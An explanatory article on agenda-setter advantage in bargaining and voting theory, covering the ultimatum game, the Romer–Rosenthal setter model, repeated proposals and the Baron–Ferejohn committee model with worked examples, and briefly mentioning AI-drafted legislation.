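# Agenda-setter advantage: why the side that drafts proposals gains more than the side that can only refuse

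## The power to propose and the power to refuse

Agenda-setter advantage is the extra gain a player in a bargain or a vote gets from writing the proposal. It tends to be large when the other side can only accept or reject the proposal. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in politics, where this arrangement is common. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives several examples: a legislature that sends a bill to a president, an executive that brings a legislature a treaty it may not modify, a board that puts a budget to the voters, and an official who takes a plan to a superior for approval.

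In bargaining theory, the side that drafts a proposal takes most of the gains from a deal, even though nothing passes without the consent of the side that can refuse. A player who holds only a veto often ends up about as well off as she would have been with no deal.

### Splitting 100 units

Suppose two people have 100 units of money to share. The proposer names a split, and the veto holder accepts or rejects it. If the veto holder accepts, each person gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. There is only one round, with no haggling. Economists call this the ultimatum game.

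Game theorists solve this game by backward induction. They work out what the last player will do in every situation she could face, then what the earlier player should do, given that he can foresee her responses. Here the veto holder moves last. She gets nothing if she refuses, so she accepts any offer above 0, whether it is 40 or 3, and is indifferent only when offered exactly 0. The proposer can therefore offer 1 and keep 99, or offer 0 and keep all 100 if he expects her to accept when she is indifferent.

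With whole units, both of those are solutions. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, shows that only the second is a solution if the players can divide the money as finely as they like. Suppose the veto holder refused 0 but accepted any positive sum. Whatever positive sum the proposer offered, she would also have accepted half as much, so no positive offer could be his best one, and offering 0 would get him nothing. The only solution left is for him to offer 0 and for her to accept it. This assumes that each player cares only about money, and real people often refuse small offers.

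Couldn't the veto holder announce in advance that she will refuse anything under 40? If the proposer believed her he would offer 40, and then neither of them could do better by changing plans alone. That makes 60–40 what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, and the same trick works for any other split. Backward induction throws out all of these except the lopsided ones, because the threat is one she would not want to carry out. Once 10 units are on the table, refusing costs her 10 units. (If the two were going to meet again, a reputation for refusing might be worth the price. In a single round it buys nothing.)

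The fall-back is what each player gets if the veto holder refuses. It was zero for both players above, but the argument also works with other values. Suppose a refusal leaves the veto holder with 30 and the proposer with 10. The surplus, which is the total gain from agreement over the fall-back, is then 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. The veto holder accepts anything above 30, so the proposer keeps nearly 70, which is his own fall-back of 10 plus almost the whole surplus. In general, if the total is T and the veto holder's fall-back is v, she gets v and he gets T − v.

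A veto guarantees its holder her fall-back, the amount she gets if she refuses, but adds almost nothing to it. In the dictator game, the second player has no veto, so a first player who cares only about money gives her nothing. A veto holder with a fall-back of zero therefore gets at most one unit more than someone with no say, while a fall-back of 30 makes her veto worth 30.

If the two people switch roles, the one who got 1 unit as veto holder gets 99 as proposer, even though the amount of money is the same. That difference of 98 units is the agenda-setter advantage in this game. Osborne attributes the one-sided result to the game's one-sided structure, and observes that letting the second player make a counteroffer can, in some circumstances, make the split more even.

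The lopsided split can also reduce the total to be divided. Suppose that before the offer, the veto holder can do some work that raises the total from 100 to 200 units and takes effort equivalent to 5 units. She would make all the effort, and the proposer would then keep nearly all of the 200. So she doesn't do the work, although both would have gained if she had been sure of getting even a tenth of the extra 100. Osborne calls this the holdup game. Even if the proposer takes only part of the extra, she will leave some worthwhile work undone.

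### From money to policy

Most political bargains are about where to set a policy on a scale, such as the size of a school budget or the level of a tax. The proposer might be the school board that writes the budget, and the veto holder the electorate that votes on it. When a bill goes to the US president, Congress is the proposer and the president holds the veto, which Congress can override with a two-thirds vote. The president must accept or reject the whole bill. A US Justice Department memorandum cites George Washington's remark of 1793 that he had signed many bills he disagreed with, because the Constitution obliged him to approve all the parts of a bill or "reject it in toto". Economists call such a proposal a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

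In politics, the law usually sets the fall-back. For example, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) write in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that if voters reject a budget, spending may drop to zero or stay at last year's figure. They add that the proposer generally has no control over which applies. Other writers call the fall-back the status quo or the reversion.

A player's ideal point is the option she likes best on the scale. A voter who would most like a school budget of $50,000 has her ideal point at 50. Her preferences are single-peaked if she likes a budget less the further it is from 50 in either direction, so she prefers 60 to 70 and 40 to 30. A voter's preferences are not single-peaked if she wants either a lavish public school or none at all because she would rather pay for a private school than accept anything in between.

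A proposer's power depends on whether others may change the text. Under a closed rule, members vote on the proposal as written, while an open rule lets them offer amendments before the final vote. The US House of Representatives sets the rule for each bill, and the House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* describes a range of rules between these two, including "structured" rules that allow only certain listed amendments. Even the House's closed rule allows amendments from the committee that reported the bill, which gives the drafter more power still.

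Gatekeeping is the power to keep an issue from coming to a vote, as when a committee holds a bill until the session ends. A gatekeeper acts before anyone has voted, whereas a veto holder acts after someone has made a proposal. Either power can preserve the fall-back, but neither alone lets its holder choose what replaces it. A committee that can both hold a bill and bring its own version to the floor under a closed rule has nearly full control of the agenda.

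### The median voter, and who puts the motion

Before the late 1970s, economists predicting a vote among options on a single scale mostly relied on a result by the Scottish economist Duncan Black. Black showed that the winning option is the one the median voter likes most, where the median voter has as many voters on one side of her as on the other.

If five voters' ideal school budgets are 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90 thousand dollars, the median is 50. The voters at 50, 60 and 90 all prefer 50 to any lower budget, such as 40, and the voters at 20, 35 and 50 all prefer it to any higher budget, such as 60. Either way, 50 wins at least three of the five votes. The same count works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, so the median voter's ideal point beats every alternative in a two-way vote. It also has some appeal as a standard of fairness, since no majority would prefer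 anything else.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that the result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension, such as the size of a budget and the share that goes to buildings. Black studied that case with R. A. Newing. According to Aldrich's *Duncan Black*, they found that even with only three voters and two dimensions, an option that beats all others is rare.

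A second condition, which is easier to miss, is that something has to bring the median voter's ideal point to a vote. According to Aldrich, the theorem assumes that anyone may propose any alternative at any time and that every vote is between two options. Somebody will then eventually propose 50, even if only the voter who wants it, and it will win. In elections, the usual explanation is that two candidates compete for office and each does best by promising what the median voter wants. Duncan Black's original median voter paper of 1948 deliberately leaves open where proposals come from: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions".

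Romer and Rosenthal thought that in many real votes, especially those on public spending, only one body can make proposals. They called that body the agenda setter. If the setter never offers the median voter's favourite budget, that voter cannot get it by holding out, because nobody else may propose it. She can only choose between the setter's figure and the fall-back.

Suppose the five voters must vote on a school board's budget. The board wants as large a budget as it can get, only the board may propose one, and if a majority rejects its proposal, the budget is zero. Suppose also that each voter prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal point. (Black's theorem does not need this assumption, but comparing options on opposite sides of a peak does.) The board proposes 80. The voters at 20 and 35 vote no. The voter at 50 is 30 away from the proposal and 50 away from zero, so she votes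 yes, and so do the voters at 60 and 90. The budget passes three to two, even though four of the five would have chosen 50 over 80 in a straight vote.

The result also depends on the fall-back. If a "no" vote means keeping last year's budget of 45, only the voter at 90 supports a budget of 80, and the board has to settle for much less. This makes it possible to tell the two theories apart, because moving a low fall-back up or down should change what passes considerably if one body controls the proposal, but not if open competition brings the median voter's ideal point to a vote.

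The board need not be acting in bad faith. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it would vote for if it could choose any amount.

AI systems may come to draft the options while people keep only the power to approve them. A city manager in Georgia has already put ordinances drafted by ChatGPT before his council, according to an investigation by the news outlet Transformer recounted in the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). In Congress, however, lawyers still rework AI drafts, as Stan reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (2026).

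### What the evidence can and cannot show

Theory can show that a result follows from certain rules and aims, but not that real players have those aims. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) lists what a modeller must specify before making any prediction: what the proposer wants, what the voters want, the rules, whether the voters look ahead or only compare the options in front of them, and who knows what. Rosenthal grants that the model he built with Romer puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

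In a laboratory, the experimenter can control most of the factors on that list. She decides what a refusal pays, writes the rules, and draws lots for who proposes. If proposers then earn more, the role explains it, because the roles were assigned by chance. She cannot control what her subjects care about. Someone who turns down 10 units out of 100 may have misunderstood the game, or may resent a mean offer more than she values 10 units, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the refusal alone. The stakes are also often small. In the first ultimatum experiment, at Cologne in the late 1970s, students split sums of 4 to 10 marks, although Osborne reports that a later experiment with much more money gave similar results.

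Field evidence comes from real institutions with real stakes, but much of the relevant information goes unrecorded. Cameron and McCarty show why counting vetoes doesn't measure the president's veto power. If Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, it never sends him a bill he would veto, so the veto shapes policy without being used. Gatekeeping is even harder to observe because the bills it stops leave few traces. In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme addressed this problem with records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where the legislatures note which organisations support or oppose a bill even if it never reaches the floor. From those positions he could estimate where the fall-back lay for blocked bills as well as for those that came to a vote. Most legislatures keep no such record. School budget votes have attracted researchers partly because the law often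 states the fall-back in dollars.

The newest studies are of AI. Researchers can show people an AI system's proposal and record whether they accept, change or reject it. These experiments show something about how individuals behave in a short task, but much less about a council or parliament that has relied on such drafts for years. A more basic obstacle to studying institutions is that US agencies already use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases, according to the law professor Bridget Dooling, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling is concerned with people who might want to challenge a rule in court, but researchers also cannot compare AI-drafted rules with the rest, because nobody outside the agency knows which rules those are.

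## The Romer–Rosenthal model of one proposer and one veto holder

Romer and Rosenthal built their 1978 model for bargains over a policy scale, where the two sides may partly agree. A school board and the median voter, for example, can both want a bigger budget than the fall-back and differ only about how much bigger. When two people split a sum of money, by contrast, whatever one gains the other loses. Later writers usually reduce the model to two players and a line of possible policies.

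### The model on a line

We can place the fall-back policy at 0, the proposer's ideal point at 1 and the veto holder's ideal point at v. Each player cares only about how close the policy is to their own ideal point, and both know all three positions. The proposer names one policy. If the veto holder rejects it, policy stays at 0.

As in the ultimatum game, the reasoning starts with the veto holder. If she refuses, she gets a policy at the distance between 0 and v from her ideal point. She therefore accepts anything no further away than that, which means any policy between 0 and 2v. (Assume that she accepts when she is indifferent.) The proposer then picks the policy in that range that lies closest to 1. The outcome is:

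- 0 if v is below 0
- 2v if v lies between 0 and 1/2
- 1 if v is above 1/2

If v is −0.2, the veto holder accepts anything from −0.4 to 0. The proposer wants to move policy up, so the best he can do is leave it at 0.

If v is 0.3, she accepts anything from 0 to 0.6, and he proposes 0.6. That is 0.3 above her ideal point, and the fall-back was 0.3 below it, so she gains nothing from the deal, while he gets a policy 0.6 closer to what he wants.

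If v is 0.7, she would accept anything up to 1.4, but he does not want to go past 1. He proposes 1, which is 0.3 from her ideal point. The fall-back is 0.7 away, so she is better off by 0.4.

A veto holder can therefore end up better off than under the fall-back. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in slides for *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, list the same three outcomes and add that the proposer "extracts all surplus". That description fits the case of v = 0.3. At v = 0.7 the proposer gets his ideal point, but the veto holder gains too, because she would have accepted a policy even further from the fall-back. When policy changes, she gets just her fall-back payoff only if v is no higher than 1/2.

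She gains when v is 0.7 because she wants nearly what he wants, but she would still do better as the proposer. If the two swapped roles, she would propose 0.7 and he would accept, so the choice of proposer changes policy by 0.3. The difference is also 0.3 when v is 0.3 (policy is 0.6 if he proposes and 0.3 if she does), and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when v is 0.5. When v is −0.2, it makes no difference who proposes, because each would veto any move the other wanted.

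### Moving the fall-back

Now hold the veto holder's ideal point at 0.5 and move the fall-back.

| Fall-back | Policies she accepts | Outcome | Distance of outcome from her ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Raising the fall-back from 0 to 0.3 lowers the outcome by 0.3, because the range she accepts is centred on her ideal point and shrinks equally from both ends. With the fall-back at 0.5, she already has what she wants, and he can't move her. Above 0.5, the outcome is the fall-back itself, since he would rather leave policy alone than propose something lower.

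If v is at most 1, the outcome for any fall-back is v plus the distance between v and the fall-back, up to a maximum of 1. The worse the fall-back is for the veto holder, the better the proposer does, until the outcome reaches the proposer's ideal point.

### What Romer and Rosenthal proved

The setter in the 1978 paper, like the school board in the earlier example, wants the largest budget that a majority will pass, so he has no ideal point at 1 to limit what he proposes. Romer and Rosenthal note that little changes if the setter is instead the group with the highest ideal budget. Such a group asks for the same amounts, up to its ideal point.

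Their first proposition compares two fall-backs, one better than the other in that no voter is worse off under it and at least one is better off. If, in each case, a majority would accept some budget larger than the fall-back, then the budget that passes under the worse fall-back is at least as large as the one that passes under the better. Anyone who would vote for a budget over the better fall-back would also vote for it over the worse one, so every budget that could pass against the better fall-back could also pass against the worse. The setter therefore has at least as many budgets to choose from under the worse fall-back.

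A cut in fall-back spending usually pleases some voters, so the first proposition often doesn't apply. The second proposition covers the common case in which the same taxes pay for the fall-back and for the proposal. If fall-back spending is already at or above the median voter's ideal, the setter can't get a majority for anything larger and keeps the fall-back. If it is below that ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve, and may raise it. With single-peaked preferences, a voter who prefers a budget of 60 to a fall-back of 40 must have an ideal point above 40, so she likes a fall-back of 30 even less. Lowering the fall-back therefore never loses the setter a vote. Romer and Rosenthal also extend the result, under some conditions, to fall-backs that come with lighter taxes than the proposal.

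They conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, a result they call paradoxical. Take the five voters from the earlier example, whose ideal school budgets are 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90 thousand dollars. If the fall-back is zero, a board that wants as much as possible can ask for 100. (The 80 in that example was below this maximum.) The voter at 50 is then indifferent between 100 and zero, and the voters at 60 and 90 are in favour of 100.

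If the board can raise 40 without a vote, the voter at 50 will accept nothing above 60, so the board proposes 60, and it passes. Four of the five voters prefer 60 to 100. They gain because rejecting the proposal no longer leaves them without schools, as it does when every tax needs the voters' consent.

### The bridge and the zero-base budget

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Building the new one means destroying the old one, and a special assessment on residents would pay for it. Three voters decide by majority, and the department wants to spend as much as possible.

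The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't include this effect, because if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on how good the old one was. When the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets approval for a bridge so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one. The department can't get any new bridge approved if the old one is good enough.

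The example also shows a limitation of the two-player version. As the old bridge improves, the voter whose consent sets the department's limit changes several times, because voters differ in how quickly they become dissatisfied as spending rises above their ideal points. In the line model, everyone judges proposals only by their distance from his or her ideal point, so the median voter always sets the limit and one veto holder can represent the whole electorate.

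Open competition would not always serve these voters better, because for some intermediate levels of the old bridge's quality, every option would lose to another and voting would never settle on one. A controlled agenda always produces a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal count as an advantage.

They also applied their reasoning to bills from the mid-1970s that would have required the US Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years and review them from a base of zero. The bills were meant to eliminate wasteful programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bills could have the opposite effect on programmes that a majority would never allow to lapse. An agency that writes the budget proposal is in a stronger position when the alternative is no programme than when the alternative is last year's budget. They concluded that a fall-back above zero would control such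 budgets better.

Romer and Rosenthal admitted that this went beyond their formal model. Unlike voters in a referendum, a legislature can rewrite an agency's request, so the warning applies most strongly when committees are too busy to do so. School budget votes fit the model more closely, and the two were already preparing a test with data from Oregon.

### What the result assumes

The model assumes that the proposer knows v. If he doesn't, proposing 2v risks a veto, and this uncertainty tends to help the veto holder. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) find conditions under which the proposer does best by letting the veto holder choose any policy between 0 and 1.

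It also assumes that nobody else can propose. A rival proposer would tend to pull the outcome from 2v towards v. Romer and Rosenthal ended their paper by asking whether competition for the setter's position would move the outcome all the way to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter some power.

The fall-back is also fixed in the model, though either side would gain from being able to change it. The proposer would move it away from v, and the veto holder would move it to v, which would leave the proposer no leverage.

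Allowing more than one offer has less predictable effects. If the proposer knows v, a second try after a refusal gets him no more than 2v. If he is unsure of v, he can learn from the refusal. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, let the proposer try once more after a defeat. In their model, he never does worse than with a single proposal and sometimes does better, and the voters may gain as well.

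Finally, voters in the model don't bluff. Bluffing would gain them nothing if there were only one offer, but if another will follow, a refusal may persuade the proposer that they are hard to please. When President Obama vetoed a bill in July 2016, he promised to sign it if Congress addressed his concerns and sent it back. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) uses that message to introduce a model in which offers can continue indefinitely. In some of the model's equilibria, strategic refusals nearly eliminate the proposer's power, but in others the proposer keeps most of it.

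### Repeated proposals to a majority

In all of these variations, bargaining ends once a proposal passes. The outcome changes a good deal if the setter can build on each success and faces a majority instead of one person. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who may propose in each of several rounds. A proposal that passes becomes the fall-back for the next round, and the policy left standing after the last round takes effect. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't commit in advance to later proposals.

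Given enough rounds, this setter gets his favourite policy in every equilibrium, wherever the fall-back starts, provided that for every other policy there is an alternative that both he and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a choice manipulable. If the condition fails, he can't get his favourite from some starting points.

Their example has four policies and a setter without a vote. These rankings for three voters, from best to worst, fit it:

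| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The fallback is Z. In two-way votes, Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X, each by two votes to one. Yet all three voters prefer Z to W.

With three rounds, the setter can propose Y, then X, then W, and each will pass. We can see why by starting from the last round, where he proposes his favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. If the current policy is Z, he gets Y; if it is Y, he gets X; and if it is X, he gets W.

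Suppose two rounds remain and Z still stands. If the voters refuse Y now, they will get Y in the last round anyway. If they accept it, they will get X. A majority prefers X to Y, so Y passes. By the same reasoning, two rounds that start from Y end at W. So in the first of the three rounds, accepting Y leads to W and refusing it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote yes.

Both would rather have kept Z, but neither can stop the other two voters from making a deal with the setter later. Voter 3 votes for a path that ends in W because the alternative is X, which she likes least.

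Earlier results had suggested that foresight protects voters. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a setter could lead short-sighted voters round a cycle like this one to any policy he wanted. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found in 1984 that voters who look ahead limit the setter if he has to fix his whole list of proposals in advance. In the example, he would then get only X. Ali and colleagues let him adapt each proposal to the previous vote, and he gets W.

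A choice on a single scale usually isn't manipulable, because once policy lies between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's, no majority will move it further towards the setter. With the median at 0.3 and the fall-back at 0, extra rounds still leave policy at 0.6. But if policy has three or more dimensions, a choice is almost always manipulable, even when the voters want nearly the same thing and the setter wants something very different. It is also manipulable whenever the bargain includes money that the setter can shift between people, because he can take from one voter and make everyone else better off. A setter with a dispute over one issue can therefore gain by bundling it with others, including issues already settled to his liking.

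The setter also needs a deadline. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reworks the example without a final round. Bargaining then stops only when the setter leaves policy alone or loses a vote, and from Z he gets no further than Y. Voter 2 prefers X to Y, but she can see that the setter would go on from X to W, her worst outcome, so she joins voter 3 in refusing. In this model, a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with one, so he has a reason to create a deadline if there isn't one already.

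The theorem also requires everyone to know everyone else's preferences, which is a lot to ask of a real legislature.

None of this works against one person with an absolute veto. In the example, the setter relies on different majorities, since voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to Z while voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y. A single person with consistent preferences gives him no such cycle to use. She can also refuse every proposal in every round, so she never has to end up with a policy she likes less than the original fall-back. If voter 1 had an absolute veto, Z would stay in place however many rounds there were.

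Requiring a larger majority does not protect voters as a veto does. Ali and colleagues show that when nine people vote on how to divide money, the setter can take everything within three rounds under simple majority rule, and within nine rounds if he needs eight votes. Each voter has a veto only if the setter needs all nine votes, and then he can't push any of them below what the original fall-back gave them.

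## Dividing a fixed sum in a committee: the Baron–Ferejohn model

In the models above, only the setter may make proposals. In many committees, any member might get to propose. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced what became the standard model of this case. A committee with an odd number of members, n, has to divide a fixed sum. A lottery picks one member to propose a division, and all members vote on it. If a majority votes yes, the members receive the proposed shares and the game ends. Otherwise, another lottery picks a proposer, possibly the same member, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Each member cares only about her own share. Nobody gets anything until a proposal passes, so the fall-back is zero.

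Suppose the sum is initially worth 1, and each failed round reduces its value by multiplying it by a factor d between 0 and 1. If d is 0.8, a share of 0.5 in the next round is worth 0.4 now. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer 1999) notes that for legislators, d might reflect the wish to deliver benefits to their districts before an election.

### The price of a vote

Under the closed rule with only two rounds, the second-round proposer is in the same position as in the ultimatum game, so he keeps everything. Before the lottery for that round, each member has one chance in n of being the proposer, so she expects 1/n of the sum. This is her continuation value, which is what she expects to get if the current proposal fails. In the first round it is worth d/n to her, so she votes for any proposal that gives her at least that much.

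The first proposer has his own vote and needs (n − 1)/2 more. He buys them at d/n each, offers the remaining members nothing, and keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n).

With no last round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Baron and Ferejohn instead look for a stationary equilibrium, in which members act the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened earlier. Every round then begins alike, and every member has the same continuation value, v. With probability 1/n she proposes, pays dv to each of (n − 1)/2 others, and keeps the rest. With probability (n − 1)/n someone else proposes, and half the time she is among the members whose votes he buys. So

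v = (1/n) × [1 − (n − 1)dv/2] + [(n − 1)/n] × dv/2.

The two terms containing dv cancel because other members receive whatever a proposer pays out, which leaves v = 1/n. The price of a vote is again d/n, so the proposer keeps the same share as in the two-round game, and his first proposal passes.

When d is 1 or very close to it, the proposer in a committee of three keeps 2/3, gives 1/3 to one colleague and gives the other nothing. In a committee of 101, he keeps 51/101, just over half, and gives 1/101 to each of 50 members, while the other 50 get nothing. His share falls as the committee grows but stays above half. If d is lower, members accept less and he keeps more, and at d = 0 he keeps everything.

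The proposer can do this because he doesn't need any particular member's vote. If a member holds out for 2/101, he can replace her with one of the 50 who were going to get nothing.

Under unanimity, the proposer needs every vote, so he must offer each of the other n − 1 members d/n, which leaves him 1 − d(n − 1)/n. With d near 1, that is about 1/3 in the committee of three and 1/101 in the committee of 101, the same as everyone else gets. The veto holder in the ultimatum game got almost nothing, but here each member has a veto and gets an equal share, because a member who refuses may be the next proposer.

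A higher chance of proposing can even reduce a member's expected share. Suppose three members face two rounds with d = 1, and the lottery picks them with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. In the first round, they accept shares of at least 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 respectively. Each proposer gives the minimum share to whichever of the other two will accept less, so the 40% member gets a share only when she proposes. She expects 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the other two expect 0.35 each.

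### When others may amend

Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, another lottery picks a different member after each proposal. She can either second the proposal, which sends it to a final vote, or offer an amendment. If she amends, the committee chooses between the two versions, and the winner is the standing proposal in the next round, when the sum is worth d times as much.

Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, works through a committee of three whose members can amend proposals. If the members are patient, the proposer offers money to only one colleague and hopes that the lottery picks her to respond. He has to offer her more than under the closed rule, because she could amend the proposal and take his place. With d near 1, he offers her 2/5 and keeps 3/5. Half the time, however, the lottery picks the third member, who was offered nothing. She substitutes a proposal that gives her 3/5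 and the first proposer nothing. The first proposer's expected share is therefore only 2/5, compared with 2/3 under the closed rule.

If d is below about 0.73, an amendment would lose too much value through delay, so the proposer prefers to satisfy both colleagues. At d = 0.5, he keeps 1/2 and gives them 1/4 each. Under the closed rule, he would have kept 5/6 and given one colleague 1/6 and the other nothing.

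Frechette and colleagues calculated the predictions for a committee of five with d = 0.8, which they then tested in the laboratory:

| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Share of each of two partners | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Share of each of the other two | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the first proposal passes | 100% | 50% |

Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also second it, which led them to mispredict how larger committees behave. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, point out that such a member may prefer to amend the proposal if she gets the chance, but still vote for it once someone else has seconded it, because rejecting it would then mean starting again. A proposer can therefore offer a few members enough to second his proposal and offer less to the others whose votes he needs.

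With 51 very patient members, the proposer keeps about 0.27, compared with 0.51 under the closed rule. Seven members get 0.054 each, 18 get 0.02 each, and 25 get nothing. The lottery has only a 14% chance of picking one of the seven, so on average about six rounds pass before a final vote. If the members are impatient, the delay can outweigh the benefit of a fairer division. At d = 0.5, the expected value of what the committee divides falls to a third. Even a member who doesn't propose then expects slightly less than under the closed rule (0.0047 against 0.0049), so everyone would have been better off without amendments.

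Britz and Gersbach consider only one family of stationary strategies, and others may exist. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, had already shown that the open-rule equilibrium isn't unique. For patient committees of up to seven members, Britz and Gersbach keep the original prediction that half of the other members would second the proposal.

### Adding a veto

Under majority rule, the proposer can replace any voter who asks too much, unless that voter has a veto. In *Voting and Vetoing*, Winter (1996) analysed bargaining in committees with veto members and found that the other members get almost nothing when delay barely reduces the value of the sum.

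In a committee of three where one member has a veto, a proposal needs her vote and one other, and each member is equally likely to propose. If the discount factor d is 0.8, the veto holder expects 0.6 of the sum in the stationary equilibrium and the others expect 0.2 each. When she proposes, she buys one vote for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and keeps 0.84. When one of the others proposes, he must pay her 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and keeps 0.52. Her expected share rises to 0.73 at d = 0.9 and approaches the whole sum as d approaches 1. She has this advantage because every coalition must include her, while the other two compete for the remaining place.

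Winter also studied ways to reduce the veto holder's power, such as setting a deadline. In the committee of three with d = 1, each member would expect 1/3 if there were only one round, because the proposer would keep everything and a veto would only destroy the money. With two rounds, the veto holder would expect 4/9. He also considered adding members without a veto, and he calculated figures for the UN Security Council, where five of the fifteen members hold vetoes.

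Unlike the veto holder in the ultimatum game, the veto holder in this committee also proposes a third of the time, which helps explain why her result looks like the reverse. If she proposed only a tenth of the time, with d still at 0.8, her expected share would drop from 0.6 to 0.25.

*Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining* (McCarty 2000) lets members differ in both their proposal rights and their veto rights, to separate the effects of the two. According to Wikisum's *McCarty*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, a veto generally helps its holder, but only if she is patient enough to use it. Its value disappears when members with identical vetoes must compete for a place in the same coalition. The right to propose is most valuable when the other members are impatient. Having more of either right usually makes the other more valuable, but vetoes stop mattering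 once the right to propose is distributed unequally enough.

Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proved a more general result. Take any voting rule in which adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose, and any level of patience for each member. Every possible division of expected shares is then an equilibrium for some set of proposal probabilities. In one of his examples, one member's vote alone decides whether a proposal passes, and she is more patient than her two colleagues. If she proposes only about 3% of the time, she expects 1/9 of the money and her colleagues expect 4/9 each.

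Voting rules still matter when the proposal probabilities are fixed, but their effect is more limited. For example, if two people are equally likely to propose and equally patient, no voting rule gives one of them everything.

### Consent without the right to propose

Now suppose that one member's consent is necessary but she never gets to propose. Let w be what she expects at the start of a round. If she refuses the proposal in front of her, she will be at the start of another round, which is worth dw to her now. She therefore accepts dw, and no proposer has a reason to offer her more. So what she can expect at the start of a round is dw:

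w = dw.

If d is less than 1, the only solution is w = 0. She gets nothing, however many rounds there might be.

To see why, suppose she hopes for 0.40 in the next round. With d = 0.9, she would accept 0.36 today. But the next proposer can make the same calculation, so she should expect only 0.36 from him, which means she would accept 0.324 today. Each repetition of this reasoning lowers the amount she would accept by another tenth, so it falls toward zero. In the committees with vetoes above, her chance of proposing stopped this decline before zero.

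When there are only two members and both must agree, each member's expected share equals her probability of proposing. Let p be one member's probability of proposing, w her expected share, and d the discount factor. When she proposes, she offers the other member d(1 − w) and keeps the rest. Otherwise she receives dw. So w = p[1 − d(1 − w)] + (1 − p)dw, which simplifies to w = p for any d below 1. A member who never proposes therefore expects nothing.

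The result requires that she value a share less if it comes later. If d = 1, the equation becomes w = w, which any share satisfies. The proposer's patience doesn't matter, because d measures only hers. Even if he is desperate for a deal and she is very patient, he offers her nothing as long as d is below 1.

If her fall-back is above zero, she still gets only that fall-back and none of the surplus, as in the one-round game. Suppose she receives an income of c in every round that passes without agreement. She then holds out for c + dw, so w = c + dw, which gives w = c/(1 − d). She would collect the same amount by refusing forever.

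Nor does it help her if several proposers take turns. Suppose A proposes in odd rounds and B in even ones. In A's rounds she expects d times what she would get from B, and in B's rounds d times what she would get from A. Her value in A's rounds is therefore d² times itself, which is again zero, and a longer rota only raises the power of d. (Rivals who make offers at the same time are another matter.)

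A known order of proposers can hurt even members who will propose later. Suppose the three members of a majority-rule committee always know who will propose next. The current proposer needs one more vote and can buy it from someone who won't be next. That member can expect at most the price the next proposer will pay for a vote, so she will accept d times that price now. The price of a vote is therefore at most d times itself, which means it must be zero. The first proposer keeps everything, whereas a random draw would have left him 2/3. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, Ali, Fan and Bernheim (2019) prove that this holds for a broad class of committees whenever members can rule out a certain number of proposers one round ahead. They suggest that rules meant to make a legislature more transparent may make power in it more unequal.

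### Fairness, talk and memory

The committee members in the model have no view about what is fair. In laboratory experiments, Frechette and colleagues found that proposers got more than their partners, but much less than the model predicts. This may be partly because the best offer is hard to calculate. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) models a proposer who doesn't know the smallest share each voter would accept, and who ignores later rounds or expects the worst from them. Her best offer can be close to an equal split. With five members, she may also do better to offer shares to three colleagues rather than the two whose votes she needs, in case one refuses.

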